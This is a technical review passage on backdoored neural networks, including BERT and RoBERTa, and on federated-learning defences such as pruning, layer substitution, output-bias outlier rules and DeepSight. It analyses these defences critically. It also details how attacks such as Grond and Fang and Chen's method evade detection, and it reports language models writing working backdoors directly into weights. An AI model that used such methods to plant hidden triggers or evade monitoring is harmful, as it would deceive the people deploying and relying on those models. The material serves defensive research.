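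A parameter can also rank high without being specific to the backdoor. The "horse" bias affects the score for every picture, with or without a plus sign, so it can easily rank near the top.

### What happens when defenders remove neurons

Pruning tests more directly which parts of a model a backdoor depends on, by switching some off and measuring attack success again. The unit removed is usually a neuron, which in an image network means a channel, the output of one filter. A channel in the last block of ResNet-18 typically has 4,608 incoming weights, so removing five of the 512 channels in one layer, about 1%, disables roughly 23,000 weights.

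Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg proposed fine-pruning in 2018 on the assumption that a backdoor occupies neurons that clean inputs hardly activate. The method removes the least active neurons and then retrains the model on clean data. Adversarial neuron pruning, from 2021, perturbs neurons' weights to find which neurons can set off the backdoor, and removes those neurons.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, tested both methods on ResNet-18 models trained centrally on CIFAR-10. They used twelve existing attacks, with 5% of the training data poisoned by default, and a new attack of their own called Grond. The table gives attack success for four of the existing attacks and for Grond, with main-task accuracy in brackets:

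| Attack | Trigger | No defence | After fine-pruning | After adversarial neuron pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Fixed patch | 100% (93.1%) | 71.7% (92.4%) | 1.1% (91.6%) |
| Blend | Second picture mixed in | 100% (94.4%) | 99.99% (93.1%) | 0.3% (93.6%) |
| WaNet | Slight warping | 99.4% (93.6%) | 4.6% (93.0%) | 0.5% (91.1%) |
| Adap-blend | Mixed in, with some true labels kept | 99.7% (92.7%) | 95.5% (92.1%) | 67.7% (86.5%) |
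| Grond | Faint noise | 98.0% (93.4%) | 99.7% (93.1%) | 94.0% (91.4%) |

Fine-pruning left seven of the twelve existing attacks with a success rate above 60%. Adversarial neuron pruning left only Adap-blend above 60% and reduced eight attacks to below 10%. The assumption about dormant neurons therefore fails for many attacks, but a better search often finds neurons that the backdoor needs.

Xu and colleagues also measured how much each channel's output changes when the trigger appears. In models with the existing backdoors, some channels responded far more strongly than any in a clean model. This is compatible with the direct counts above, because training can move nearly every weight while the backdoor's effect passes mainly through a few prominent channels. A federated server could not find those channels this way, because the measurement requires the trigger.

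A backdoor also doesn't have to depend on prominent channels. The Grond attack suppresses them during training, which spreads the backdoor through the network. At least 84% of its triggered inputs still activated the backdoor after each of four pruning methods. Xu and colleagues applied the same technique to other attacks, and most became harder to remove. The concentration that pruning exploits therefore seems to be a common by-product of poisoned training rather than something a backdoor requires.

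Pruning can also fail because the backdoor shares neurons with the main task. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026) studies an attack on spiking networks, whose neurons communicate through brief pulses. The attack leaves every label correct. The experimenters removed the least active neurons in the penultimate layer until accuracy had fallen by four percentage points. Attack success stayed the same in three of the tested combinations of data and network and fell by at most 28 points in the others. The two largest falls varied so much between runs that the paper attributes them to chance. The paper's explanation is that the model learns the trigger with neurons that clean inputs already use, so there are no dormant neurons to remove.

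*Backdoor Attacks on Discrete Graph Diffusion Models* (2025) reports a similar trade-off in a model that generates molecules. After the defenders pruned 10% of neurons and retrained the model on clean data, the attack still succeeded 95% of the time. Pruning 20% reduced the success rate to 67%, and pruning 30% reduced it to 54%. But the share of valid molecules in ordinary use fell from 97% at 20% pruning to 86% at 30%.

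*Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2025) says that defences based on fine-tuning have largely overtaken pruning, and that pruning methods often fail to identify the parameters responsible for a backdoor. Its own method learns a selection of parameters to remove that must eliminate the backdoor when applied, and whose inverse must preserve it. This is a stricter test than removal alone, since pruning can also eliminate a backdoor by damaging something that many functions share.

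All these experiments start from a finished model, whereas a federated server checks updates during training. Like replacing whole layers with clean ones, the experiments can show which neurons a backdoor depends on, but not whether a server could use those neurons to tell malicious clients from honest ones.

### Small edits that suffice

An attacker who edits weights directly can confine the change to a small part of the model, whereas gradient descent spreads it out. Qi, Zhu and Xie (2021), in *Subnet Replacement*, planted backdoors in trained image models by replacing "a very narrow subnet". They needed to know the network's architecture but not its weights. *Towards Practical Deployment-Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks* (2021) reports that the approach also works with physical triggers.

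Wang and colleagues recently asked five language models to write backdoors into the weights of their three test models without any training. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, reached 100% attack success in all three. It changed six parameters out of about 235,000 in the digit network, where accuracy stayed at 94.99%. In ResNet-18 it changed 0.75% of the parameters, and accuracy fell from 91.96% to 90.53%. In the fine-tuned Qwen model it changed 0.02% of the parameters, and accuracy fell from 94.79% to 94.50%.

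The other four language models also planted a working backdoor in the digit network, but they changed between 913 and 8,475 parameters. The same hidden behaviour can therefore depend on very different numbers of weights, and there may be no unique set of parameters that carries the backdoor for a given network and trigger. Changing more parameters did not make an attack stronger either. Tencent's Hy4 altered 11.3 million parameters of the Qwen model, about a hundred times as many as Astra, yet the attack success rate stayed at about 1%. Wang and colleagues tested one trigger per network and evaluated the edited models they had, so their figures don't show how often such an edit would succeed.

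Fang and Chen (2023), in *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning*, tested small edits in a federated setting with 20 clients, four of them malicious. Their attack manipulates about 1% of the weights, choosing those that matter least to the main task, and combines this with ordinary poisoned training. They measured what each part contributes while the server limited the size of the model's weights and added noise to them. The figures are attack success rates after 50 rounds:

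| Data | Poisoned training alone | With manipulated weights | With an optimised trigger as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 86.95% | 88.90% | 99.01% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 50.81% | 71.41% | 98.77% |

On CIFAR-10, the manipulated weights added only two percentage points. They made a larger difference on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, but even there the attack relied on training that could change the other 99% of the weights. Fang and Chen consider this training necessary to connect the trigger to the attacker's chosen class. It also makes the update look more like a benign one. Their result is evidence that unimportant weights can help a backdoor, but not that 1% of the weights contain it.

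The attack also got past the robust learning rate, a defense in which the server takes a separate vote on each parameter. The server reversed about the same share of parameters as in a baseline with plain averaging, because changing a small fraction of weights hardly affects the vote. A distributed backdoor attack raised that share considerably.

Ordinary poisoned training can change far more weights than a backdoor needs. In the digit network of Wang and colleagues, changing six weights produced the same backdoor as poisoned training that changed 214,748. A server that searched for tiny, isolated edits would have missed the poisoned training, although it is the simpler attack to carry out.

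Changed weights also do not look unusual just because there are few of them. Concentrating an edit in fewer weights requires larger changes, as the "horse" score example shows. By the dilution formula above, this should help a server that already knows which weights to inspect. But six weights can lie anywhere in a network, and each change may still be within the range that honest clients produce. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) describes a sparse backdoor that three existing detectors could barely distinguish from a clean model.

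### Weights that honest clients leave alone

In federated learning, a backdoor also has to survive later rounds, in which honest clients keep changing the model. Zhang, Panda and colleagues designed the attack Neurotoxin (2022) around the finding that a backdoor lasts longer in parameters that honest clients rarely change, because their training overwrites less of it.

This does not guarantee that the backdoor lasts. Fang and Chen compared Neurotoxin with their own attack under three defences that clean up the shared model after averaging. Both attacks got past all three on CIFAR-10. On Tiny-ImageNet, Neurotoxin's success rate soon fell as training continued, while their attack remained effective. Two of the defences retrain the shared model and the third prunes it, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of honest updates.

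A weight that helps a backdoor last may also make it easier to notice. Suppose honest updates have a standard deviation of 0.01 on a busy weight and 0.001 on a quiet one. A malicious shift of 0.005 is then half a standard deviation on the busy weight and five on the quiet one. A server that compares raw distances would treat the two shifts alike. To tell them apart, it would have to divide each weight's update by that weight's usual variation. It would also have to search many quiet weights at once, which raises the risk of false alarms.

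Wang and colleagues' digit network may contain an extreme case. Clean training left about 22,900 of its parameters exactly unchanged, and poisoned training left 2,500 fewer. Pixels in the corners of these pictures are almost always black, and the weights attached to a black pixel get no gradient if its value is zero. The trigger was a white patch in the lower-right corner, which may account for some of the extra changes. If so, malicious clients in a federated version would alter weights that honest clients hardly ever change, and a server could look for those alterations. The attacker could avoid this by moving the patch to the middle of the picture, where honest clients change the weights in every round.

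## Swapping layers between clean and backdoored models

Pruning shows whether a backdoor survives without certain neurons. An experimenter who also has a clean copy of the network can swap whole layers between it and the backdoored copy, measuring attack success after each swap. Zhuang, Yu and colleagues (2023) developed this into a procedure called layer substitution analysis in *Backdoor Federated Learning by Poisoning Backdoor-Critical Layers*. They designed it to help attackers choose which layers to alter, but it also measures which layers a backdoor depends on.

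### The procedure

The experimenter makes the clean copy by training the current shared model on clean data until it stops improving, then makes the backdoored copy by training a duplicate of the clean copy further on triggered data. Both have the same structure, so every layer in one has a counterpart in the other.

The experimenter then replaces one layer of the backdoored copy with its clean counterpart, measures attack success on held-out triggered inputs, puts the original layer back and moves on to the next. Each layer's score is the fall in attack success:

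fall for layer l = (attack success of the backdoored copy) − (attack success with layer l replaced)

The last stage works in the opposite direction, copying backdoored layers into the clean copy. The experimenter starts with the layer that had the largest fall in attack success, then adds the layer with the next largest, and so on. The experimenter stops when attack success reaches a set fraction of the backdoored copy's (Zhuang and colleagues use 0.95). The layers copied by then are the backdoor-critical layers.

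Suppose the backdoored copy has an attack success rate of 96%, so the target is 0.95 × 96%, or 91.2%. Replacing layer A lowers the rate by 60 points, layer B by 30 and layer C by 5. Suppose also that copying A into the clean model gives a rate of 40%, and copying both A and B gives 93%. Because 93% exceeds the target, A and B are critical and the experimenter doesn't need to try C.

A "layer" here is a parameter tensor. ResNet-18 has 62 of them, so the procedure needs 62 replacements and at most 62 rounds of copying. It tests only a tiny fraction of the 2⁶² possible sets of tensors.

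In federated learning, a client also has few pictures to measure with. If 100 clients split the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures, each has about 500 for both training and testing. With 100 triggered test pictures and a true success rate of 90%, the standard error of the measured rate is three percentage points. Chance can therefore change the ranking of layers with similar scores, or when copying stops.

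### What each direction of swap shows

Replacing a layer in the backdoored model with the clean version tests whether the backdoor depends on that layer's changes. Copying layers from the backdoored model into the clean one tests whether those layers are enough to create the backdoor. Both tests are causal because each swap changes nothing else in the model.

The two tests can give different results. Suppose three layers each add 4 points to the "horse" score when the plus sign appears, and "horse" wins if they add at least 3 in total. Any one layer is enough to create the backdoor, but replacing one still leaves 8 points, so none of them looks necessary. If "horse" instead needs 9 points, replacing any one layer breaks the backdoor, but no single layer can create it.

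*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the same asymmetry in a technique that overwrites a network's internal signals instead of its weights. When a behaviour needs two components together, disrupting them one at a time reveals both, while restoring them one at a time reveals neither. When either component is enough, the reverse is true. Heimersheim and Nanda also warn that backup components can take over part of a task when another component fails, making the original look less important than it is.

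The tests can disagree even in a network without backups. In *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, Khemais (2026) studies an idealised network in which components add their outputs. Khemais constructs pairs of inputs for which copying any one component's signal from one input to the other flips the answer, but deleting any one component from the weights does not. In small trained transformers, the idealised model predicted the effect of deletions less accurately when the components interacted more strongly.

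Layer substitution works less well when several layers can each support the backdoor. Replacing any single layer then barely weakens the backdoor, so the ranking is mostly noise. The copying stage would still end with a sufficient set, but the set might include layers that contribute nothing, because the procedure doesn't test whether a smaller set would be enough.

A two-layer network without nonlinearities shows how interactions affect the scores. Call the clean weight matrices W₁ and W₂, and the changes from poisoned training ΔW₁ and ΔW₂. As Li, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Defending against Backdoor Attacks via Module Switching*, write it, the poisoned training adds this to the network's function:

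W₂ΔW₁ + ΔW₂W₁ + ΔW₂ΔW₁

Copying only the backdoored first layer into the clean network adds W₂ΔW₁. Replacing only the first layer of the backdoored network with the clean one removes both W₂ΔW₁ and the interaction, ΔW₂ΔW₁. The interaction therefore counts toward both layers' scores under replacement, but toward neither when layers are copied one at a time.

Li and colleagues report that the interaction is typically much smaller than the other two terms. If the matrices were single numbers, with every original weight equal to 1 and every change equal to 0.1, the separate terms would be 0.1 each and the interaction would be 0.01. But if each change were 2, the separate terms would be 2 each and the interaction would be 4. Training to convergence on poisoned data may produce larger interactions than light fine-tuning.

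A swap can also break a backdoor because the layers no longer fit together. Foroughi, Rastegar and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Layer-Specific Vulnerabilities to Backdoor Attack in Federated Learning*, note that each layer depends on the outputs of earlier layers, and that inserting backdoored layers into a clean model often lowers both accuracy and attack success. Zhuang and colleagues reduce this mismatch by starting the backdoored model's training from the clean model, but they rank layers by attack success alone. A swap that destroys the backdoor but leaves main-task accuracy intact is better evidence that the layer has a specific role in the backdoor than a swap that lowers both.

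### How many layers are critical

The clearest result comes from a small network that classifies pictures of clothing. Zhuang and colleagues call it a five-layer network, but only four of its layers have parameters, with eight tensors in total. Only fc1.weight, which holds the weights of the first fully connected layer, was critical. Replacing any other tensor in the backdoored model with its clean version left the backdoor working. Copying fc1.weight into the clean model transferred the backdoor, but copying the other seven tensors did not. Moving the trigger to other parts of the picture didn't change the result.

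In ResNet-18, the number of critical tensors depended on the trigger. Zhuang and colleagues tested fixed patterns, dynamic triggers made by a generator network, and a photo filter that changes the whole picture.

| Trigger in ResNet-18 | Critical tensors | Share of the 41 weight tensors | Share of all 62 tensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pattern | about 4 | 9% | 6% |
| Dynamic | 17 | 41% | 27% |
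| Photo filter | 3 | 7% | 5% |

Zhuang and colleagues give the percentages in the third column without a denominator. The total must be about 41 tensors, because 17 tensors make up 41% and three make up 7%. ResNet-18 has 41 tensors when its 21 bias tensors are excluded. The 9% for fixed patterns presumably has the same denominator, which would make it 3.7 tensors, so it may be an average.

The final layer's weights were critical for all three fixed patterns (a square, an apple and a watermark), but some of the other critical tensors differed between patterns. With the photo filter, three convolutional tensors were critical and the final layer was not. A server therefore can't assume that every backdoor in ResNet-18 depends on the final layer.

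The number of critical tensors also depended on training settings. At a learning rate of 0.1, four or five tensors were critical after 20 to 50 passes over the data. At 0.01, the count rose from seven after 20 passes to ten after 50. Zhuang and colleagues describe this maximum as 10 out of 62 layers, or 16%. Those ten are 24% of the weight tensors.

They also report that repeating the analysis with different initial weights usually identified the same layers. However, the caption of the figure they cite describes repeats from the same initial weights, so it is unclear how far the result applies to different ones.

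No bias tensor was critical in their image networks. This makes sense for the output layer, where a bias adds the same amount to a class's score for every picture and so can't make the answer depend on a trigger. The result is less obvious for earlier layers, where a bias can help set the level at which a unit responds to a trigger. Output biases may still help detect attackers, as the softmax calculation above shows.

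The pattern was different again in language models. Zhuang and colleagues analysed BERT and its smaller variant DistilBERT, which they trained to classify the sentiment of film reviews, and an older recurrent network (an LSTM) that predicts the next word in Reddit posts. Less than a quarter of all tensors were critical, but about half of the weight tensors were, which is not a small subset.

In BERT and DistilBERT, the critical tensors included linear layers in various blocks and attention weights near the output. The final linear layer was not critical in either model. In the LSTM, all the critical tensors were in the encoder layer.

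*Backdoor Token Unlearning* (Jiang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) reduced the success of word and sentence triggers in BERT to below 10%. It overwrote parts of suspicious words' embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words at the input, and then briefly retrained the model on clean data. This result is compatible with the previous one, although it appears to locate the backdoor at the opposite end of the network. Overwriting a trigger word's embedding can make the word unrecognisable, which stops the backdoor wherever the rest of it is stored. Restoring a clean embedding layer, by contrast, would leave the word recognisable to the later layers.

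### Few layers can hold most of the parameters

A backdoor that depends on one tensor out of eight sounds concentrated, but the tensor in question is almost the entire network. The small network's two convolutional layers and its pooling step turn each 28 × 28 picture into 64 channels of 12 × 12 values, or 9,216 numbers. The first fully connected layer links each of these to 128 units:

9,216 × 128 = 1,179,648 weights

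fc1.weight contains 98% of the network's 1,199,882 parameters, assuming the convolutions don't pad the edges of the picture. With padding, the share would be slightly higher. Copying this layer into the clean model makes it nearly identical to the backdoored one. The other seven tensors have only about 20,000 parameters in total, so it isn't surprising that copying them didn't transfer the backdoor.

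Zhuang and colleagues suggest that deeper layers are more often critical because they combine simple features, such as edges, into complex ones. In the small network, the size of fc1.weight could explain the result just as well. Copying random portions of fc1.weight to find how many weights the backdoor needs could separate the two explanations.

Size doesn't fully explain which tensors are critical. The final weight tensor of ResNet-18 was critical for every fixed pattern, but it connects 512 signals to ten classes and so has only 5,120 of the model's about 11.2 million weights, or 0.05%. It was not the only critical tensor, and the convolutional tensors that were also critical may be much larger.

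ResNet-18's convolutional tensors range from 1,728 weights to about 2.4 million, so three of them could hold anywhere from 0.4% to 63% of the network's parameters. The largest are in the last block, and Zhuang and colleagues found that deeper layers were more likely to be critical. A critical set of only a few tensors may therefore hold a substantial share of the parameters.

This affects how much a server could gain by inspecting only the critical layers. By the dilution formula above, comparing only fc1.weight would improve the separation by less than 1%, even if the attacker's whole deviation lay there. Comparing only ResNet-18's final-layer weights could improve it about 47-fold, but the backdoor also depends on other tensors.

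A backdoor can depend on a layer that doesn't look unusual. When Zhuang and colleagues applied MultiKrum to each layer separately (a later section describes this test), the final weights stood out clearly, but the critical convolutional layers barely did.

### How fixed the critical set is

The procedure identifies layers that carry the backdoor in one trained copy. It doesn't show that a backdoor could not use other layers. Zhuang and colleagues compared attacks confined to critical tensors with attacks confined to the same number of other tensors, while the server ran FLAME:

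| Network | Attack success with critical tensors | Attack success with non-critical tensors |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 83.9% | 3.4% |
| ResNet-18 | 89.9% | 46.5% |

The server accepted almost all the malicious updates in every case, so detection does not explain the differences. The result for VGG-19, another image network, is consistent with a small set of tensors being indispensable. In ResNet-18, a backdoor in the other tensors worked nearly half the time. The attack also kept a high success rate after the experimenters dropped a random 60% of the critical tensors. These attacks ran over many rounds of training, in which the rest of the network could adapt, so they do not directly repeat the swap test.

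The set of critical layers can also change as training continues. Zhuang and colleagues say it is similar from round to round, but when they identified the layers once, in the first round, and reused that list, attack success was 37.9%. Attack success averaged about 95% in their main experiment with the same network, data and plain averaging, where they updated the list every round.

Like Zhuang and colleagues, Foroughi and colleagues (accepted at IEEE ICC 2026) used the small network with clothing pictures, and ResNet-18 and VGG-19 with CIFAR-10. They lowered the threshold from 0.95 to 0.8 and trained the backdoored copy from the shared model instead of the clean copy. Their attack on the layers they identified reached a 97% success rate in ResNet-18 under FLAME.

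They also found that identifying the critical layers less often made little difference, and concluded that these layers "generally remain consistent" during training. They inferred this from attack success rather than by comparing the layers themselves. Updating the list of layers at intervals is also a weaker test of stability than never updating it, which may explain why their result looks more stable than the 37.9% above.

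The study confirms that layers chosen by substitution can support a backdoor in these three networks. It includes no count or list of the critical layers, so it doesn't independently confirm how many there are or which ones they are. Foroughi and colleagues also trained the inserted layers further on triggered data before using them, so the attack's success doesn't show that the copied layers would have been enough without that training.

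Li and colleagues tested a defence that builds a new model out of modules from two existing ones. In RoBERTa-large, a language model with 144 swappable modules, they combined a clean model with one whose backdoor always worked. Attack success fell to 12.2%, while accuracy on ordinary text was 96.1%. When they averaged the two models' weights instead, attack success was 39.3%.

The defence searches for which modules to take from each model. Three searches produced arrangements that agreed at only 10 of the 144 positions, and Li and colleagues conclude that the defence doesn't rely on a narrow set of critical layers. But each arrangement takes roughly half its modules from each model. If a backdoor needed five particular modules and the choices were random, only about one arrangement in 32 would keep all five. Very different arrangements could therefore each break a backdoor that depends on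 a small set of modules.

### Backdoors and memorised examples

A picture of a dog with a plus sign and the label "horse" is mislabelled, so we might expect a network to store it as it stores other wrong labels. Maini, Mozer and colleagues found in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023) that networks do not confine memorised labels to particular layers. They trained two ResNets and a vision transformer, a network that processes a picture as a sequence of patches, after giving 10% of the training pictures random wrong labels.

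Their first test of the layers resembles the replacement stage of layer substitution. They rewound one layer of the trained network to an earlier point in training and measured accuracy on the mislabelled pictures. Rewinding the final layers had little effect. The layers that mattered varied between networks, and they also mattered for correctly labelled pictures.

Maini and colleagues then reset one layer to its initial values and retrained it on correctly labelled pictures only, with the other layers frozen. For most layers, the network again gave nearly all the mislabelled pictures their wrong labels. Since the retraining used none of those pictures, the other layers must have held the necessary information. If the wrong labels don't return, the test is inconclusive, because retraining may have produced a different solution in that layer.

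Maini and colleagues had to switch off about five neurons on average to change the network's answer on a mislabelled picture, compared with about 16 for a correctly labelled one. (In convolutional layers, they counted each channel as one neuron.) These neurons were scattered over several layers, so memorisation can depend on few neurons without being concentrated in few layers.

Zhuang and colleagues suggest that their result differs because the tasks differ. A backdoor links one trigger, such as a plus sign, to one label, whereas memorising a set of hard examples requires more changes to the parameters. Randomly labelling 10% of the CIFAR-10 training set produces 5,000 pictures with no shared feature that predicts their labels, so the network has to learn thousands of separate exceptions, which may depend on different neurons. The results for ResNet-18 loosely fit this explanation, since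 varying triggers involved 17 tensors and a consistent photo filter involved only three.

This explanation has not been tested, and the two studies also used different methods. Maini and colleagues trained on correct and wrong labels together from the start, whereas Zhuang and colleagues added the backdoor to a network that had already learned its main task. The rewinding test also has no equivalent of copying layers into a clean model.

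The comparison would be more direct if an experimenter applied the retraining test to a backdoor, by resetting a critical layer of a backdoored network and retraining it on clean pictures only. If the backdoor returned, the other layers would have held enough information to restore it. The drop in attack success after a simple swap would then be partly due to a poor fit between the clean layer and the backdoored layers around it.

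## Detecting attackers from the final layer alone

Zhuang and colleagues found no backdoor in their image networks that depended on an output bias, but Bias Outlier Detection, a method from Wilkerson and colleagues, uses only the output biases. In Wilkerson and colleagues' small CIFAR-10 network, it uses the ten output biases and ignores the other 832 biases and all 536,768 weights. They chose these ten after comparing a malicious client's update with an honest client's in each round. The ten values differed clearly between the two clients, and the difference persisted over 50 repeated runs.

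### Four statistics and a rule

For each client, the server takes the ten changes in the output biases and computes their minimum, maximum, standard deviation and skewness. Skewness is positive if the values have a longer tail on the high side and negative if the longer tail is on the low side. The server then ranks all the clients in the round on each statistic and accepts a client only if

minimum > 75th percentile of the clients' minimums

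maximum < 50th percentile of the clients' maximums

and either the standard deviation or the skewness is below its own 50th percentile. It averages the accepted updates and discards the rest.

The softmax calculation above shows why the minimum and maximum are useful. If ten clients share the CIFAR-10 training pictures evenly, each has 5,000, including about 500 dogs. An attacker who relabels half of its dogs as horses lowers the dog bias by about 0.05η and raises the horse bias by the same amount on the first step from an untrained model. Honest clients' class shares vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.0042, so the lowest of an honest client's ten bias changes is typically around −0.0065η. The attacker's lowest change is nearly eight times as large.

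Skewness doesn't help in this example, because the dog bias falls as much as the horse bias rises. It would help against an attacker who relabelled pictures from all nine other classes as horses. One large rise and nine small falls give a skewness of about 2.7, whereas honest clients' values scatter around zero.

### How many clients can pass

A percentile threshold limits how many clients can pass, whether or not there is an attack. If a client passes only when its value is above the 75th percentile, at most three of ten clients can pass in any round. If one of the ten is malicious, the server rejects at least six of the nine honest clients.

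Wilkerson and colleagues explain the first threshold as a way to exclude clients with abnormally large negative values. The 25th percentile would fit that description better, since it would reject only the quarter of clients with the most negative minimums. The 75th percentile rejects three quarters of them and keeps only the least negative quarter. They may have ranked the minimums by size, ignoring the sign. But even then, only half of the clients can have a maximum below the median. The table gives the lowest possible false positive rate under both readings:

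| Clients in the round | Malicious | Most that can pass, as printed | Lowest false positive rate, as printed | Lowest false positive rate, milder reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 3 | 67% | 44% |
| 40 | 4 | 10 | 72% | 44% |
| 33 | 3 | 8 | 73% | 47% |

The real rates are probably higher, because a client has to meet all the conditions at once. The printed algorithm also has no step for a round in which no client passes.

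The rule therefore works more by selecting the clients whose output biases changed least than by testing for outliers. An ordinary outlier test could do better when clients have similar data. In the example above, a fixed limit of −0.02η on the minimum would reject the attacker and almost certainly keep all nine honest clients.

Wilkerson and colleagues can't have run exactly the printed settings, because those settings contradict the results of a second version of the method. This hybrid first applies the bias rule and then applies the robust learning rate of Ozdayi and colleagues to the accepted updates. For ten clients, the paper sets the threshold for the vote on each parameter at 4. Three accepted clients can never produce a margin of 4 votes, so the server would reverse every parameter in every round and the model could not learn. Under the milder reading, up to five clients could pass,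 but all five would have to agree on a parameter's direction for the server not to reverse it. The hybrid still reached 74.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so the experiments must have used a lower threshold for the hybrid, a different acceptance rule, or both. The paper links to public code, which should settle the question.

### Results with similar clients

Wilkerson and colleagues trained for 200 rounds and compared their method with several defences, including Lockdown, which confines each client's training to a subset of the parameters and prunes those on which too few clients agree. A tenth of the clients were malicious. In the first three experiments there were ten clients, and in the fourth, 40 clients trained the small CIFAR-10 network while four attackers split a plus sign among them. Each cell gives main-task accuracy, then attack success:

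| Defence | CIFAR-10, small network | CIFAR-10, ResNet-9 | Clothing pictures | CIFAR-10, split trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 79.5%, 91.0% | 85.1%, 43.2% | 93.4%, 100.0% | 78.7%, 66.0% |
| Robust learning rate | 54.1%, 3.6% | 57.5%, 8.0% | 92.5%, 0.0% | 71.8%, 8.5% |
| Lockdown | 53.7%, 69.5% | 85.1%, 6.3% | 89.9%, 69.0% | 13.6%, 84.2% |
| MultiKrum | 79.5%, 99.8% | 76.1%, 47.7% | 93.3%, 99.5% | 77.0%, 4.9% |
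| Bias rule | 73.7%, 8.3% | 77.9%, 12.4% | 92.2%, 0.7% | 72.8%, 4.5% |
| Hybrid | 74.2%, 7.3% | 78.2%, 8.3% | 91.9%, 1.8% | 72.6%, 3.8% |

The bias rule weakened the backdoor in all four experiments. None of the three older defences did so without a large loss of accuracy in at least one experiment. On ResNet-9, however, Lockdown weakened the backdoor more and kept more accuracy than the bias rule. Against the split trigger, MultiKrum, which uses the whole update, blocked the attack about as well as the bias rule and kept four more points of accuracy.

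The robust learning rate also looks worse here than in its original evaluation, where Ozdayi and colleagues reported 77.5% accuracy with 40 clients and an unsplit trigger. With ten clients and a threshold of 4, at least seven clients (70%) must agree on a direction, compared with 60% in the original experiment. The stricter vote may explain part of the fall in accuracy to 54.1%.

On CIFAR-10 the bias rule lowered accuracy by 5.8 to 7.2 points, as one might expect if the server discards most of the honest updates. The loss could be larger if the same clients pass in every round. A client's label mix doesn't change, so the three with the most even mixes might keep passing, and the model would learn from 15,000 pictures instead of 50,000. Wilkerson and colleagues don't report false positive rates, so this remains a guess. Averaging three randomly chosen honest clients per round would show how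 much accuracy the server loses from using fewer updates alone.

The strength of the attack is also slightly unclear. In one passage the attackers relabel half their dog pictures, and in another they poison half their data. If the second were correct, the labels would shift much further and the attackers would be easier to find.

### Results with dissimilar clients

The non-IID experiment uses handwritten digits from 3,383 clients, 33 of whom take part in each round. The attackers draw a plus sign on their 1s and label them as 7s. Wilkerson and colleagues found the biases much harder to separate in this data. Attack success after 200 rounds was:

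| Defence | 10% malicious | 30% malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Bias rule | 0.84% | 98.7% |
| Robust learning rate | 0.16% | 99.89% |
| Hybrid | 1.6% | 1.5% |

With 10% attackers, accuracy was 94.2% for the bias rule, 92.6% for the hybrid and 87.3% for the robust learning rate. The comparison leaves out plain averaging, so it doesn't show how much the bias rule reduced accuracy or how well the attack would have worked without a defence. High accuracy is also weak evidence that the server rejected few honest clients, because thousands of clients hold similar digits.

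The failure suggests that some attackers had flatter biases than most honest clients, which is plausible when honest clients hold very different mixes of digits. If the attackers always had the most extreme biases, the least extreme quarter would contain only honest clients even with 30% attackers, so a larger share of attackers wouldn't by itself make a rule based on ranks fail.

The jump from 0.84% to 98.7% may also reflect a feedback effect. The attackers' bias shift fades once the shared model has learned the backdoor, so if enough attackers get past the rule in the early rounds, more get past it later. If the rule keeps the backdoor out from the start, the shift remains and the attackers stay detectable. A modest increase in the number of attackers could therefore change which of these outcomes occurs.

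The hybrid succeeded with 30% attackers, although both of its parts failed. The robust learning rate used a threshold of 7, so 20 of the 33 clients had to agree on a direction. If all ten attackers push the same way, they need only ten of the 23 honest clients to agree with them, and 11 or 12 would do so on average if their directions were random. If the bias rule first removes some of the attackers, the rest may be too few to decide the vote. This explanation assumes a threshold lower than the printed 7, which would require unanimity because the bias rule accepts at most eight clients.

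The hybrid also loses most of the advantage of partial inspection. The bias rule needs only ten numbers from each client, while the vote needs every parameter of every accepted update. The vote takes little computation, but the server must again have access to nearly everything the accepted clients send, unless a cryptographic protocol counts the signs for it.

### DeepSight and the variety of labels

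Rieger, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) used the output layer in *DeepSight* to avoid rejecting honest clients merely for being unusual. They reasoned that an attacker must poison much of its data to have much influence on the average, because clipping prevents it from making up for a small poisoned share by enlarging its update. A client that poisons that much data trains on an unusually narrow set of labels, which is visible in the output layer.

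To measure this narrowness, the server adds up the sizes of all changes to the bias and incoming weights of each output class c:

E_c = |change in b_c| + Σₗ |change in w_cl|

It then squares each total and divides each square by the sum of all the squares, so multiplying the whole update by ten doesn't change the results. Finally, it counts the classes whose result exceeds a fraction of the largest one. The fraction is 1% or 1 divided by the number of classes, whichever is greater. A client is suspicious if its count is no more than half the median count.

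With ten classes the fraction is a tenth, so a class counts if its total is more than about 32% of the largest total. Suppose an attacker's totals are 100 for horse, 80 for dog and 20 for each of the other classes. Only horse and dog count. If the median client has ten classes that count, the boundary is five, so the attacker is flagged as suspicious. An honest client with pictures of only two animals could be flagged for the same reason.

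DeepSight therefore doesn't reject individual clients on this count. It groups clients that seem to have similar data and rejects a group if at least a third of its members are suspicious. The grouping combines three comparisons:

- the cosine distances between the clients' output-bias updates,
- the normalised totals for each class,
- the changes in each model's predictions on 20,000 random inputs.

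The server repeats the last comparison with three sets of inputs, which requires six million predictions per round for 100 clients. This comparison also needs each client's complete model, so DeepSight offers none of the privacy that partial inspection might provide.

Rieger and colleagues tested the method on word suggestion, with 10 attackers among 100 clients, and on detecting malicious network traffic, with 25 attackers among 100. Attack success fell from 100% to 0% in both tests, and the server rejected no honest clients. FLGuard, a defence that compares whole updates, also stopped both attacks. But only 20.4% of the clients it rejected in the word-suggestion test were malicious, so it must have rejected about 39 of the 90 honest clients.

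DeepSight's boundary helps explain the difference. If all clients have similar counts, none falls below half of the median, so the server can accept everyone, whereas the bias rule has to reject someone in every round. Word suggestion is also a favourable test, because honest writers use many of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary while an attacker concentrates on one.

The filter depends on heavy poisoning. In the network-traffic test it missed all 25 attackers when they poisoned 5% of their data, and six of them at 8% or 10%. It also missed attackers with more varied goals. Rieger and colleagues made the attackers hide several phases of a malware attack at once and averaged attack success over nine types of device:

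| Phases hidden | No defence | Filter only | Clipping only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
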